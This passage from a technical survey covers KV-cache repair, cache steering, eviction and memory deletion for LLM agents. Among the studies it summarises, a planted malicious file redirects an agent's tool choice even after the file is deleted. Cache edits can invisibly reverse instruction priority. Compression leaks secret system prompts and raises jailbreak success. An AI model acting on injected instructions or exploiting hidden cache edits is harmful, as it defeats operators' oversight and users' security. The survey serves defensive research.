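Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, recompute the regions of the suffix most relevant to the next question. Their method scores each suffix token by its similarity to the question's words, groups the tokens into sentences or similar units, and recomputes the highest-scoring units. They tested it on long texts that gave two numbers for the same name, after deleting one of the numbers. They compared three ways of using the same scores to choose which 2% of the suffix to recompute. Qwen3-8B answered 7.3% of questions correctly when they recomputed the highest-scoring individual tokens, 75.0% with the best single window, and 89.6% with several regions.

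Repairing several regions of the cache can cover evidence far from the edit, which repairing a single window beside the edit can't. But the repair is meant for one question, and another question about the same context may depend on parts of the suffix that are still stale.

PatchKV combines the two approaches. It uses the lengths of the three parts to predict how far serious errors extend beyond the edit, and recomputes that stretch. It also recomputes the distant blocks that received the most attention when the model processed the old context, and reloads the rest of the suffix at reduced numerical precision. Recomputing the distant blocks raised the share of outputs that matched a full recomputation by 10 to 14 percentage points.

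### Replacing only the deleted passage

A repair can also leave the whole suffix stale and compensate by replacing the cache entries of the deleted passage. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small adapter to produce these substitute keys and values from the passage and the cache before it. During training, the model receives the substitutes together with the old suffix, and the adapter learns to make the model answer as if the passage had never been there.

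The attention work in this step doesn't depend on how much text follows the deleted passage. If the prefix, deleted passage and suffix have lengths $|P|$, $|E|$ and $|S|$, it grows as $|E|(|P|+|E|)$, whereas the work of recomputing the suffix grows as $|S|(|P|+|S|)$. As contexts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time for deletion and answering rose by 29.6% with KVEraser, but rose to 17.6 times its initial value with full recomputation. Both methods were almost always correct on a test with one deleted number and one retained number.

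The methods' results come from different tests, so the accuracies below don't rank them.

| Method | What it recomputes or learns | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window after the edit (Mao and colleagues) | The edit and the next 32 tokens; no training | 13 to 21 times as fast as processing the whole context again | Recovery of 0.94 or more if the answer is beside the edit, under 0.1 if it is 250 tokens away |
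| Relevant regions (Yu and colleagues) | 5% of the suffix, chosen for each question; no training | 1.16 to 1.43 times as fast, including the time to answer | Within 0.1 percentage points of full processing on two models |
| PatchKV (Yang and colleagues) | About 9% of the suffix in one test; needs calibration for each model | 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast as recomputing the suffix | At least equal to full recomputation in six of nine settings |
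| KVEraser (Li and colleagues) | Substitute vectors for the deleted passage; needs a trained adapter for each model | 2.9 to 4.4 times as fast on questions, 10.7 times on tool choice | 85% to 91% on questions, 86% on tool choice |

In the tool-choice test, the researchers inserted a malicious file that directed the agent to a particular wrong tool, then deleted it. With KVEraser, the agent still chose the attacker's tool in 14 of 100 cases and never chose another wrong tool. When the researchers only told it to ignore the file, it chose the attacker's tool in 38 cases. When they removed the file's own cache entries and shifted the rest into place, it chose a wrong tool in 72 cases, mostly the attacker's. The cache entries for the text after the file, computed while the file was still present, were therefore enough to redirect the agent.

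A repaired cache can produce the right answer and still carry the influence of deleted text. Yu and colleagues warn that unrefreshed entries may retain deleted information and that their method doesn't guarantee privacy. In one setting, PatchKV scored nine points higher than full recomputation, and Yang and colleagues suggest this is because old entries can preserve details that a summary dropped from the text. Keeping those details is useful after compaction, but it defeats the purpose when an operator deletes a passage to make the agent forget it.

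### Answers that depend on earlier requests

When a server reuses repaired entries across requests, the cache's contents can depend on earlier requests. In *Request Order Matters*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that follows 15 American stocks through a window of 84 short documents. At each step, the agent drops the oldest document and adds a new one. The server loads the remaining documents' cached vectors and recomputes 5% of the reusable tokens.

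Gu and colleagues sent the same 7,735 prompts to Qwen3-8B in five different orders, starting each time with an empty cache, and compared the answers to each prompt across orders. The answers differed in 69.0% of comparisons when the server recomputed the individual tokens whose keys had changed most, and in 26.1% when it recomputed mostly whole documents. Repeating one order reproduced every answer exactly, so random variation wasn't the cause.

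An ordinary test would not have revealed this. When the researchers cleared the cache before every request, the two methods matched full recomputation in 94.0% and 92.6% of cases, which was not a significant difference. They were also close when requests arrived in chronological order. In the other four orders, agreement with full recomputation fell to 19.8–41.5% for scattered tokens and ranged from 54.3% to 91.7% for documents. Both methods produced the first token about 5.7 times as fast as full processing.

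Continuous stretches again did better in a smaller comparison on 500 prompts. In a shuffled order, scattered tokens gave 38.6% agreement, although they accounted for 99.7% of the measured change in the keys. All the continuous selections gave at least 89.4% agreement, including documents chosen at random, which accounted for only 4.8% of the change. The task was to copy details from one document, so the figures could differ for agents that reason across several documents.

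In the update rule from the first section, the cache was a function of the current weights and context, $k_t = P(\theta_t, c_t)$. On a server like this one, the cache also depends on earlier requests, so the text and the weights don't fully determine what the agent will do. If several agents share the cache, one customer's order can change another customer's answer. An operator who compares the delivery agent before and after the Lyon correction would have to clear the cache before each run. Otherwise, some of the difference could come from requests the server processed in between.

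## Steering and compressing cached activations

Cache repair tries to make stored vectors match text that has changed. Researchers also change a model's internal vectors without changing the text, to make the model behave differently. Servers that run short of memory delete cache entries whose text is still in the context. When vectors are changed or deleted without a change to the text, an operator can no longer tell from the context what information the model is using.

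### Adding a direction at every step, or once

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal representations as it runs. To find the vector, researchers collect pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour they want ($p^+$) and one that doesn't ($p^-$). They record the representation $f_\ell(p)$ that each prompt produces in layer $\ell$, average the differences over $N$ pairs, and add the result with strength $c$:

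$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_\ell(p_i^+) - f_\ell(p_i^-)\right], \qquad h_\ell^* = h_\ell + c\,s_\ell$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one pair. For the delivery agent, the pairs might show the same requests handled with and without asking the customer to confirm the address. Adding the vector should then make the agent ask for confirmation more often.

Researchers usually add the vector again at every token the model generates. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, made a single edit to the KV cache instead. After prefill, they changed the stored key and value of the last prompt token in every layer:

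$$K_\ell^* = K_\ell + c^k S_\ell^k, \qquad V_\ell^* = V_\ell + c^v S_\ell^v$$

The vectors $S^k$ and $S^v$ come from applying the same averaging to keys and values. The researchers wanted small models to reason step by step, so their pairs contrasted examples that included reasoning with examples that gave only answers. Every later token can attend to the edited position. The edit added almost nothing to the model's usual 10 milliseconds per token, while activation steering raised this to about 15.

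Across six models and four tests, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 comparisons when the model always took its most probable next token, but in only 14 of 24 when it sampled. It was about level with adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which it beat in 13 of 24. It also made answers longer, from 156 to 297 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the percentages of correct answers were:

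| Test | Unsteered | Step-by-step prompt | Cache steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.0 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 40.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| MATH (a subset) | 66.2 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

On MATH, cache steering alone raised the score by 7.4 points, the prompt alone lowered it by 3.5, and the two together lowered it by 1.3. The combined result is about 5 points below the sum of the separate effects, so the benefit of this cache edit depended on the wording of the prompt.

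### Editing values and leaving keys alone

In a smaller model, Belitsky and colleagues got their best results with a strength of 0.3 for keys and about 6 for values. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, found that keys tolerate this kind of arithmetic badly. When Pustovit added difference vectors to both keys and values at a strength of 1, only 27% of the outputs were still valid code. The likely reason is rotary position embedding: adding keys from different positions mixes incompatible rotations, while values have none to mix. (Multiplying a key by a number is safer because it leaves the key's direction alone, and *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses this to strengthen instructions.)

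Ordinary activation steering also seems to act more through the attention values than through the attention scores. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined vectors that control refusal and found that freezing the attention scores made little difference, while blocking the vector's effect on the values made a large difference.

Pustovit therefore steered with values only:

$$V_{\text{steered}} = V_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}}), \qquad K_{\text{steered}} = K_{\text{base}}$$

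Here $V_{\text{good}}$ comes from code examples that handle errors and $V_{\text{bad}}$ from matching examples that don't. On a nine-point scale of defensive coding, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama-3.1-8B from 1.47 to 2.47. Text in the prompt scored much higher, at 3.67 and 3.80. At a strength of 3, Llama still wrote valid code every time, but Qwen only 20% of the time.

Pustovit says that no text could have produced the steered cache. This is plausible because there are finitely many texts of a given length, each producing one cache, while $\alpha$ can take any value. When Pustovit instead precomputed a cache from factual text and loaded it, the outputs on 700 questions were the same as with that text in the prompt.

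For a steered cache, the rule $k_t = P(\theta_t, c_t)$ no longer holds. A log of the agent's text will contain no trace of the edit. The edit also disappears when the server discards the cache and runs prefill again, so an operator who relies on it has to save the vectors and reapply them. *Memory Inception* (2026) takes a middle course by inserting cache entries computed from text, but only at selected layers. The paper measures the change in the targeted personality trait and any drift in others.

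Steering can interfere with facts in the same cache. Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B the passages needed to answer 200 questions and steered it towards a formal style:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Questions answered correctly | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 67.0% | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 0.28 |
| 2.0 | 40.5% | 0.32 |

Pustovit also combined a vector for defensive code with one for documentation. The two were almost at right angles, and Pustovit concludes that they compose without interference. Qwen's defensive-coding scores support this. They were 0.40 with neither vector, 1.27 and 0.73 with one, and 1.67 with both, so the combined gain was only 0.07 more than the sum of the separate gains. But the effects on documentation weren't additive, even though the vectors were almost at right angles. Those scores were 0.00, 1.00, 3.80 and 3.40, in the same order,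 so the combined gain was 1.40 less than the sum of the separate gains.

### Strengthening one instruction and weakening another

Researchers can also scale stored values. Suppose the delivery agent's system prompt requires the address in the customer's record, but a later message says to use the one from her last order. Developers intend the system prompt to take priority, but models often follow the message. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) multiply the stored values of the instruction that should take priority by $1+\gamma_+$ and those of the conflicting one by $1-\gamma_-$. These factors are usually 3.5 and 0.25.

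If $w_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ and $m_t$ the factor applied to its value, the output of an attention head becomes

$$o = \sum_t w_t\,(m_t v_t) = \sum_t (w_t m_t)\,v_t$$

This has the same effect on the output as scaling the attention weight itself, but without changing the weights of the other tokens.

The method first runs prefill and estimates how much each instruction contributes, through each attention head, to the first word of the answer. It then edits only the heads where the conflicting instruction contributes more. In one set of conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 6.8% of the time before the edit and 83.5% after it. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying the model must always follow the instruction did not raise compliance above 32% in any of the three models tested.

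A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6, which is unsurprising because the user message contains the question. Gentler weakening ($\gamma_- = 0.25$) kept the score at 64.2 and still raised compliance to 60.6%. When the two instructions agreed, the standard method lowered scores by only two points on average, but scores on two safety tests fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points, which is a reason to be wary of leaving it on when the instructions don't conflict.

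The edit works in either direction. Zeng and colleagues also tested conflicting demands attributed to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. Weakening the senior person's demand cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed it from 42.1% to 14.9%. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore reverse the priority of two instructions without changing their text.

### Do steering edits build up?

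Belitsky and colleagues prefer a single edit partly because they expect repeated ones to compound. A vector added in one layer changes the keys and values in the layers above, which are then cached. Later tokens attend to these altered entries and also have the vector added to them directly. They offer this as an intuition, not a measured result, for why activation steering is so sensitive to its settings.

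*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations in which the cache persisted between turns. With the averaging method described above, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model began repeating itself. With the paper's own steering method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%. It also fell with an ordinary system prompt, which edits no activations, from 91% to 71%, so part of the loss may come from the length of the conversation.

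Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the cache's contribution directly. VERS shortens mathematical reasoning by steering a model away from rechecking its work. At each paragraph break after an initial delay, it adds a unit vector $N$, scaled to the size of the current representation:

$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha\,\|h_t\|\,N$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the representation. At this setting, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 45.8% fewer tokens on school mathematics, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 points. On competition problems, models of several sizes lost between 3 and 7 points of accuracy.

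Vitenko cites earlier work in which editing every token made the output incoherent within a few turns. To test whether the effects of sparser edits also accumulate, Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran the same text through the model twice, once with the vector added at the same places as before and once without it. Immediately after a steered break, the next token's probability changed by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the remaining tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio of probabilities between the two runs was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

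So these cached edits had very little direct effect, although the other 0.9% is about 22 tokens per answer, and changing one of them could redirect the reasoning. The test also holds the text fixed, so it doesn't measure how steering could last through the text the model writes. If the vector stops the model from writing "Wait", everything it writes afterwards builds on text without that doubt.

The depth of the edit may matter too. VERS adds its vector about 70% of the way up the model, so only the keys and values above that point change. In Li's experiments on stale caches, conclusions were already readable a third of the way up, below the layers VERS changes, and replacing the entries that held them could reverse a decision.

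Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a steering effect persists across layers by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. Subtracting it early removed the effect, so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a lasting internal state. The effect survived only when they subtracted late, at depths where unrelated vectors also began to change the answer. In two selected cases, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that a suitable prompt normally makes, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that size.

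The same researchers also produced an edit that did last. They trained models to write down a puzzle's state after every move, then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible symbol. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. In one version, it stayed on the altered path about 86% of the time at each of the next three states.

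| Test | Where the edit acts | What the researchers compared | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-turn conversations | Throughout the conversation | Quality of replies at different turns | Loss of control over time, whatever the cause |
| Vitenko's repeated runs | One layer, at paragraph breaks | Probabilities of identical words with and without the edits | The direct effect of edited cache entries |
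| Shih and colleagues' subtraction | One token, between two layers | Answers after removing the vector at different depths | Whether the effect outlasts the vector within one pass |
| Shih and colleagues' puzzle | The token for the current state | The states that the model writes next | Whether later steps compute from the altered value |

These results are compatible. Frequent edits may accumulate where sparse ones don't, and an edit's effect can last if the model uses it in a computation and writes the result into the text. But the tests also differ in model, vector and task, so spacing alone may not explain the different results.

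The design in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) bears on this more directly. It steers only the first few positions, so any later effect must come through the cache or through words already written. The same is true of Belitsky and colleagues' single edit. When they used it to impose a style of reasoning by analogy, every answer began with "Just like". The edit may therefore work largely by setting the opening words, after which the text keeps the style going. Vitenko's method of repeating a run with identical words could separate the effect of the cache from that of the words.

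### Eviction as an unintended edit

Long sessions can overflow a graphics processor's memory, so some servers compress the cache by evicting entries, which means deleting the keys and values of selected tokens. The text stays in the context, but the model can no longer attend to all of it. This can unintentionally change the agent's behaviour. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* that compression can make a model ignore one instruction while still following another.

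The researchers tested five cache eviction policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a rule against revealing the instructions, followed by an ordinary directive about how to answer. As compression increased, the models mostly kept following the directive, but they increasingly revealed its text when asked. Under the heaviest compression they revealed less of it, because they had lost that text too. When the directive came first and the secrecy rule last, compliance with the directive fell much more.

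Most of the policies deleted a larger share of whichever instruction came first. A policy that keeps recent tokens favours the end of the prompt. SnapKV does this less directly, by keeping the tokens that the last few tokens attend to most, and those last few belong to the final instruction. K-Norm deleted nearly equal shares of both instructions but still performed badly because it often deleted the wrong words.

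Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If instruction $X$ has $n_X$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens and the cache has room for $b$, then $X$ keeps

$$b_X = \mathrm{round}\!\left(b\,\frac{n_X}{n}\right)$$

With room for 100 tokens, a 60-token secrecy rule would keep 20 tokens and a 240-token directive would keep 80. The original policy then chooses which tokens to keep within each instruction. The table gives the average of the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

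| Policy | What it keeps | Gain, Llama3 | Gain, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | Tokens that the last few attend to most | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | Tokens with the highest attention | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | Tokens with the most attention in total | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | Tokens with short keys, which tend to attract attention | 0.024 | 0.014 |

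The gain is large only for StreamingLLM, and some of the smallest gains are within their margins of error. Protecting specific words from eviction also helped, but someone has to choose those words.

Giving each instruction an equal share treats all instructions as equally important and equally easy to shorten. But a short rule such as "ask before redirecting a parcel" may need every word. Chen and colleagues also compressed a fixed prompt before use, whereas a running agent has to compress a growing context in which it's harder to tell where each instruction begins and ends.

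Salle and colleagues found that compaction can also lose rules, but an operator can read the summary and notice the omission. After eviction, the rule is still in the text, so reading the text doesn't reveal the loss. Eviction also doesn't reliably erase a passage's influence, because later cache entries may retain conclusions drawn from it.

### Compression and refusals

Eviction can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a compressor that passes only a quarter of the prompt's tokens to the later layers. The success rate of adversarial prompts rose from 30% to 63% when a different model wrote them, and from 44% to 51% when Llama itself wrote them.

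Ni and Lao's remedy averages contrasts, as steering does, but uses the result to choose which tokens to keep. They compute the average difference between keys from harmful and harmless prompts, then make tokens whose keys point in that direction more likely to be dropped, except for the first few tokens and those with the highest importance scores. At the best setting, the success rate fell from 68% to 13%, while the average score on a set of long-document tasks fell by about one point, on top of the 1.6 points already lost to compression. A much stronger penalty raised the success rate to 78%, which they attribute to the loss of content that the model needs.

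The explanation for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. Ni and Lao suggest that compression weakens refusals partly by deleting the words that reveal a harmful request, but their penalty makes those words more likely to be deleted. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a standard refusal phrase. Incoherent answers would therefore count as successes, which could account for some of the rise in measured attack success under the strongest penalty.

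## Updating and deleting records in external memory

A record in external memory can influence every later session, while an edit to the context or the cache rarely outlasts the current one. An operator can usually delete the record with one command, but the agent may already have used it to write other records, which the command doesn't delete.

### How memories come to be written from memories

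In the delivery example, a model extracted the fact "the customer lives in Leeds" from a message. An embedding model then indexed the fact by turning it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search retrieved the fact for the June order, and the agent wrote the kettle record with the fact in its context. In July, a model condensed several records into a summary.

Later searches can return any of these records, and the agent can use them to write new ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured this by having a small model write the memory for 128 sessions of long conversations. In each session, the model saw the new messages and the three most similar earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. It had an average of 24.8 other records in view when it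 wrote each memory, and through those records the average memory traced back to 167 turns.

### Four ways to change a record

Memory systems differ in what they mean by "forget". Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory commands. It separates soft deletion, which preserves a record for auditing, from hard deletion, and lets an operator forget, archive or demote old records. The main options leave different things behind:

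| Operation | Effect on the Leeds record | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The text changes to "lives in Lyon" | Records written from the old text, and often the old text itself in a history table |
| Mark as outdated | The record gains an end date or a "deleted" flag | The full text, its vector and all derived records |
| Lower its priority | The record ranks lower in searches | Everything, and a close enough query can still return it |
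| Erase | The database drops the record | Derived records, and copies in unused database pages, index files and backups |

The right choice depends on the reason for the edit. If the customer has moved, marking the address as outdated preserves her order history. If she asks the shop to forget where she lived, the shop has to erase the address. Ding and colleagues found that many systems let unused memories fade, which doesn't satisfy a deletion request. They also found that systems usually update a record without rechecking others derived from its old value. In one system, Cognee, outside programs can't delete individual records because Cognee doesn't expose the identifiers it assigns to them.

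### Deletion by provenance

To delete derived records as well, the system needs provenance, a record of which items it computed from which others. The procedure is:

1. Whenever a model writes a memory, store a link to it from every record that the model had in view.
2. When someone deletes a record, follow the links forwards to find everything reachable from it.
3. Withdraw all of these records from retrieval.
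4. Work through them from earliest to latest. Remove those with no other support, and rebuild the rest from records that survive or that the system has already rebuilt.
5. Check the rebuilt records and make them available again.

Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete record A below.

| Record | Written from | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A. Message: "I live in Leeds" | – | Deleted |
| B. Message: "Mornings suit me best" | – | Kept |
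| C. Order for a kettle | – | Kept |
| D. Fact: "the customer lives in Leeds" | A | Removed |
| E. "Kettle sent to Leeds, 12 June" | C, D | Rebuilt from C as "the customer ordered a kettle" |
| F. Summary: "northern England, prefers mornings" | B, D | Rebuilt from B as "prefers mornings" |
| G. Plan: "use the morning van from the northern depot" | F | Rebuilt from the new F as "book a morning slot" |

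A search for "Leeds" would miss F and G, but the links lead to both. G has to be rebuilt after F, because rebuilding it from the old summary would reintroduce the northern depot.

If she has moved to Lyon, the operator can replace A with a new message and follow the same links. D, F and G then need new text, but E should stay unchanged because the kettle did go to Leeds. The graph identifies the records that the old address influenced, but someone still has to work out which of them are now false by separating statements about the present from statements about the past.

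Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, withdraw every affected record before repairing any, so that the agent can't act on an outdated one in the meantime. Rebuilding costs model calls, so they choose which records are worth it. If rebuilding record $i$ has value $w_i$ and cost $c_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the system rebuilds it and 0 otherwise, they maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs the rebuilt } j$$

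A larger $\lambda$ saves more effort and restores fewer records. A standard graph algorithm, minimum cut, finds the exact optimum.

Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM. After a change, those systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records available to the agent. Withdrawal reduces this to zero by design if the provenance links are complete, so the rebuilding results are more informative. On records of tool use, rebuilding everything possible restored 48.8% of the repairable records after a correction, which supplies a replacement, but 24.6% after a deletion. On long memory tasks, it restored 5.5% after a deletion. Selective rebuilding recovered more than 90% of what full rebuilding did, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

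### DeLLM's deletion graph

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, applies the same idea to conversations. The system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model, and records which messages it places in the context of each reply. The set of messages that depend on message $m$ is

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m':\; m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

To delete $m$, DeLLM removes this whole set, including any reply in which the model ignored $m$.

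The contents of each context therefore determine how much a deletion destroys. Most chat systems include the previous exchange in every context, which links each reply to the one before, so deleting the tenth message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM instead gives the model up to five of the most similar earlier messages, leaving out any that aren't similar enough. This lowered accuracy on questions about past conversations from 84% to 79% with one model, but raised it on a test with many longer messages.

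Ohrimenko tested deletion with 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. After a request to delete one statement, GPT-4.1-nano could still answer questions about it 96% of the time with ordinary memory, 2.5% with DeLLM and 1% with no memory. DeLLM lost none of the facts it was supposed to keep. Deleting every message similar to the request matched DeLLM's deletion only by removing so many messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

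DeLLM tracks how information flows through the model, so it can't link two messages that the user wrote independently. If a customer says in March that she lives in Leeds and in April that she walks to work past Leeds Town Hall, deleting the first message leaves the second, which still suggests where she lives. Information can also survive in fragments that a search for the whole would miss. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored a code only as three separate parts, with a public rule for joining them, and models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

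### Erasure along the lineage

A record removed from the agent's view may remain on disk. Ameur and colleagues ran Mem0 on six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the relevant memories and deleted them. No live memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets were still in the files. Mem0's history table keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the database file behind its search index also contained deleted text.

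Copies can also remain in vector databases, many of which only flag a deleted vector and leave it in the index file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that a trained model can reconstruct text from these leftover vectors. It proposes encrypting each user's vectors and discarding the key on deletion. This method, called cryptographic erasure, makes every copy of the data useless, including those in backups.

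On its own, that remedy doesn't reach the memories that a model derived from the deleted one. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, therefore makes the keys follow the provenance graph. Each record $o$ has a public tag $t_o$, and the system holds a secret state $S$. The key for an original message is $k_o = F(S, t_o)$, and the key for a derived record with parents $p_1$ to $p_m$ is

$$k_o = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_o)\big)$$

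HKDF is a standard function that turns secret inputs into a key, and $\|$ joins the inputs. To forget a message, the system replaces $S$ with a version that can compute every key except that message's, an operation called puncturing. Without the key for message A in the Leeds example, nobody can compute the key for fact D or the later keys that depend on it, including the delivery plan's. Linera doesn't have to locate any of the copies. But the guarantee assumes that no copy of the old $S$ survives, so an operator must keep $S$ out of ordinary backups.

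Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in the conversations, asked each system to forget them, and then tried to recover them using every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered | Records erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| A separate key for each record, or for each period | 22 | 35 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar records in view as parents | 3 | 56 |
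| Linera, counting every record in view as a parent | 0 | 526 |

The 22 secrets in the second row survived only in text that the model had written from the deleted messages. The last two rows differ because the model sometimes used a record that the similarity test had missed. Counting everything in the model's view avoids this, because text that the model never saw, directly or through other records, can't have influenced what it wrote. DeLLM counts everything in view for the same reason.

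This safety is expensive. If users delete a random share $p$ of all turns, a memory that depends on $f$ turns survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

With $p$ at 1%, a memory based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 turns has a 16% chance. The measurements agree closely. In a larger run with a 7-billion-parameter model, deleting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of memories written from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but 3.8% of memories written from four turns at a time. Answer scores with the whole-session memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then recovered to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from surviving turns. The four-turn memories also scored higher before any deletion (31.8), so an operator who expects deletion requests has little reason to let the model write memories from long contexts.

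DeLLM and Linera would identify much the same records but handle them differently. DeLLM controls what the model can see, and Ohrimenko notes that marking messages as unavailable would be enough for this. Linera also protects against someone who later obtains the disks, but an operator can't undo a mistaken deletion. Neither system covers copies that have already left it or traces in the model's weights.

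### Deleting a record from a running agent

When a record is deleted mid-session, the agent may already have used it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what deletion achieves in that case in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. In 280 episodes, the agent received a piece of information, such as a home address, through its memory or a tool. It then used the information in an answer, and sometimes also in a summary or a plan. The researchers applied different ways of forgetting to copies of the same session, then gave the agent a task for which the information would usually be useful.

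They judged each method by comparing the agent with a twin that had never received the information. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column gives the range across three sets of tasks, and the third shows how much the agent's tool calls differed from the twin's.

| Method | Episodes in which the information reappeared | Difference from the twin | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
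| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the original passage | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the passage and everything derived from it | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Start again without the information | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Start again, but reuse the cache from before it arrived | 0% | 0 | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |

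Deleting the memory record gave exactly the same results as doing nothing. The information was still in the answer, summary, plan and KV cache. Telling the agent to forget made the information reappear less often in all three sets of tasks. The rate fell to 0% in one set, but the final request in that set never called for the information. When the researchers asked the agents that had been told to forget six questions, including "what were you told to forget?", every agent revealed the information in at least one answer.

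Selective replay rebuilds the session from the point where the information arrived:

1. Use the provenance graph to find the step $\tau$ at which it first entered.
2. Cut the cache back to just before that step, and restore a saved copy of the environment.
3. Feed in the later inputs again, with the information removed.
4. Let the model write new answers, summaries and plans. Simulate any tool call with outside consequences, so that the agent doesn't book a second parcel.

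Everything before step $\tau$ is correct, because the twin would have computed the same thing. If the agent uses its whole state at every step, anything from $\tau$ onwards may depend on the information. An exact method must therefore recompute up to $T - \tau + 1$ of the session's $T$ steps. If "Leeds" entered at step 90 of 100, the method must recompute up to 11 steps.

Most of the ninefold saving over a full restart comes from reusing the earlier cache, which many servers do anyway. Compared with a restart that also reuses the cache, selective replay recomputed about a third fewer tokens. Even this advantage depended on knowing which later turns were unrelated to the deleted information. The researchers had set the share of unrelated turns at half, and with a share of zero the two methods recomputed the same number of tokens.

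When only the information's own entries were deleted from the cache, the information still reappeared in up to 93% of episodes, and the agent's actions differed more from the twin's than when nothing was deleted (0.47 versus 0.38). Li's experiments with order statuses suggest that this happens because later cache entries can hold conclusions drawn from the deleted text.

Yao and colleagues also tested for influence that a word search can't detect. An agent chose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn an earlier wish to avoid one of them. The twin picked the other company 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the memory record, the agent picked the other company every time and never mentioned the reason. Removing the original passage reduced the rate to 80%, and selective replay reduced it to 32%.

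Selective replay assumes that the delivery agent's later inputs would have been the same, although a customer who received different replies might have written something else. It also can't undo a booking that the courier has already accepted.

### Control when writing and when reading

A perfectly maintained memory can still mislead the agent. The record "Kettle sent to Leeds, 12 June" is true and should stay in memory, but the agent shouldn't use it to address a new parcel. A retrieval filter can exclude the record from that task, but it can't supply the Lyon address if the agent never saved it.

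Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, tested the two kinds of control separately and together in PLACE, a system built on Mem0. The write control determines what each message should change, updates the store and then reads it back to check. The read control passes on only records that match the person, subject, time and status in question. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter model. An agent passed every check only if the store was correct, the model received the right records and no forbidden ones, and the answer was right.

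| Control | Passed every check | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0.68 |
| Write only | 41.7% | 0.79 |
| Read only | 0% | 0.65 |
| Both | 66.7% | 0.71 |

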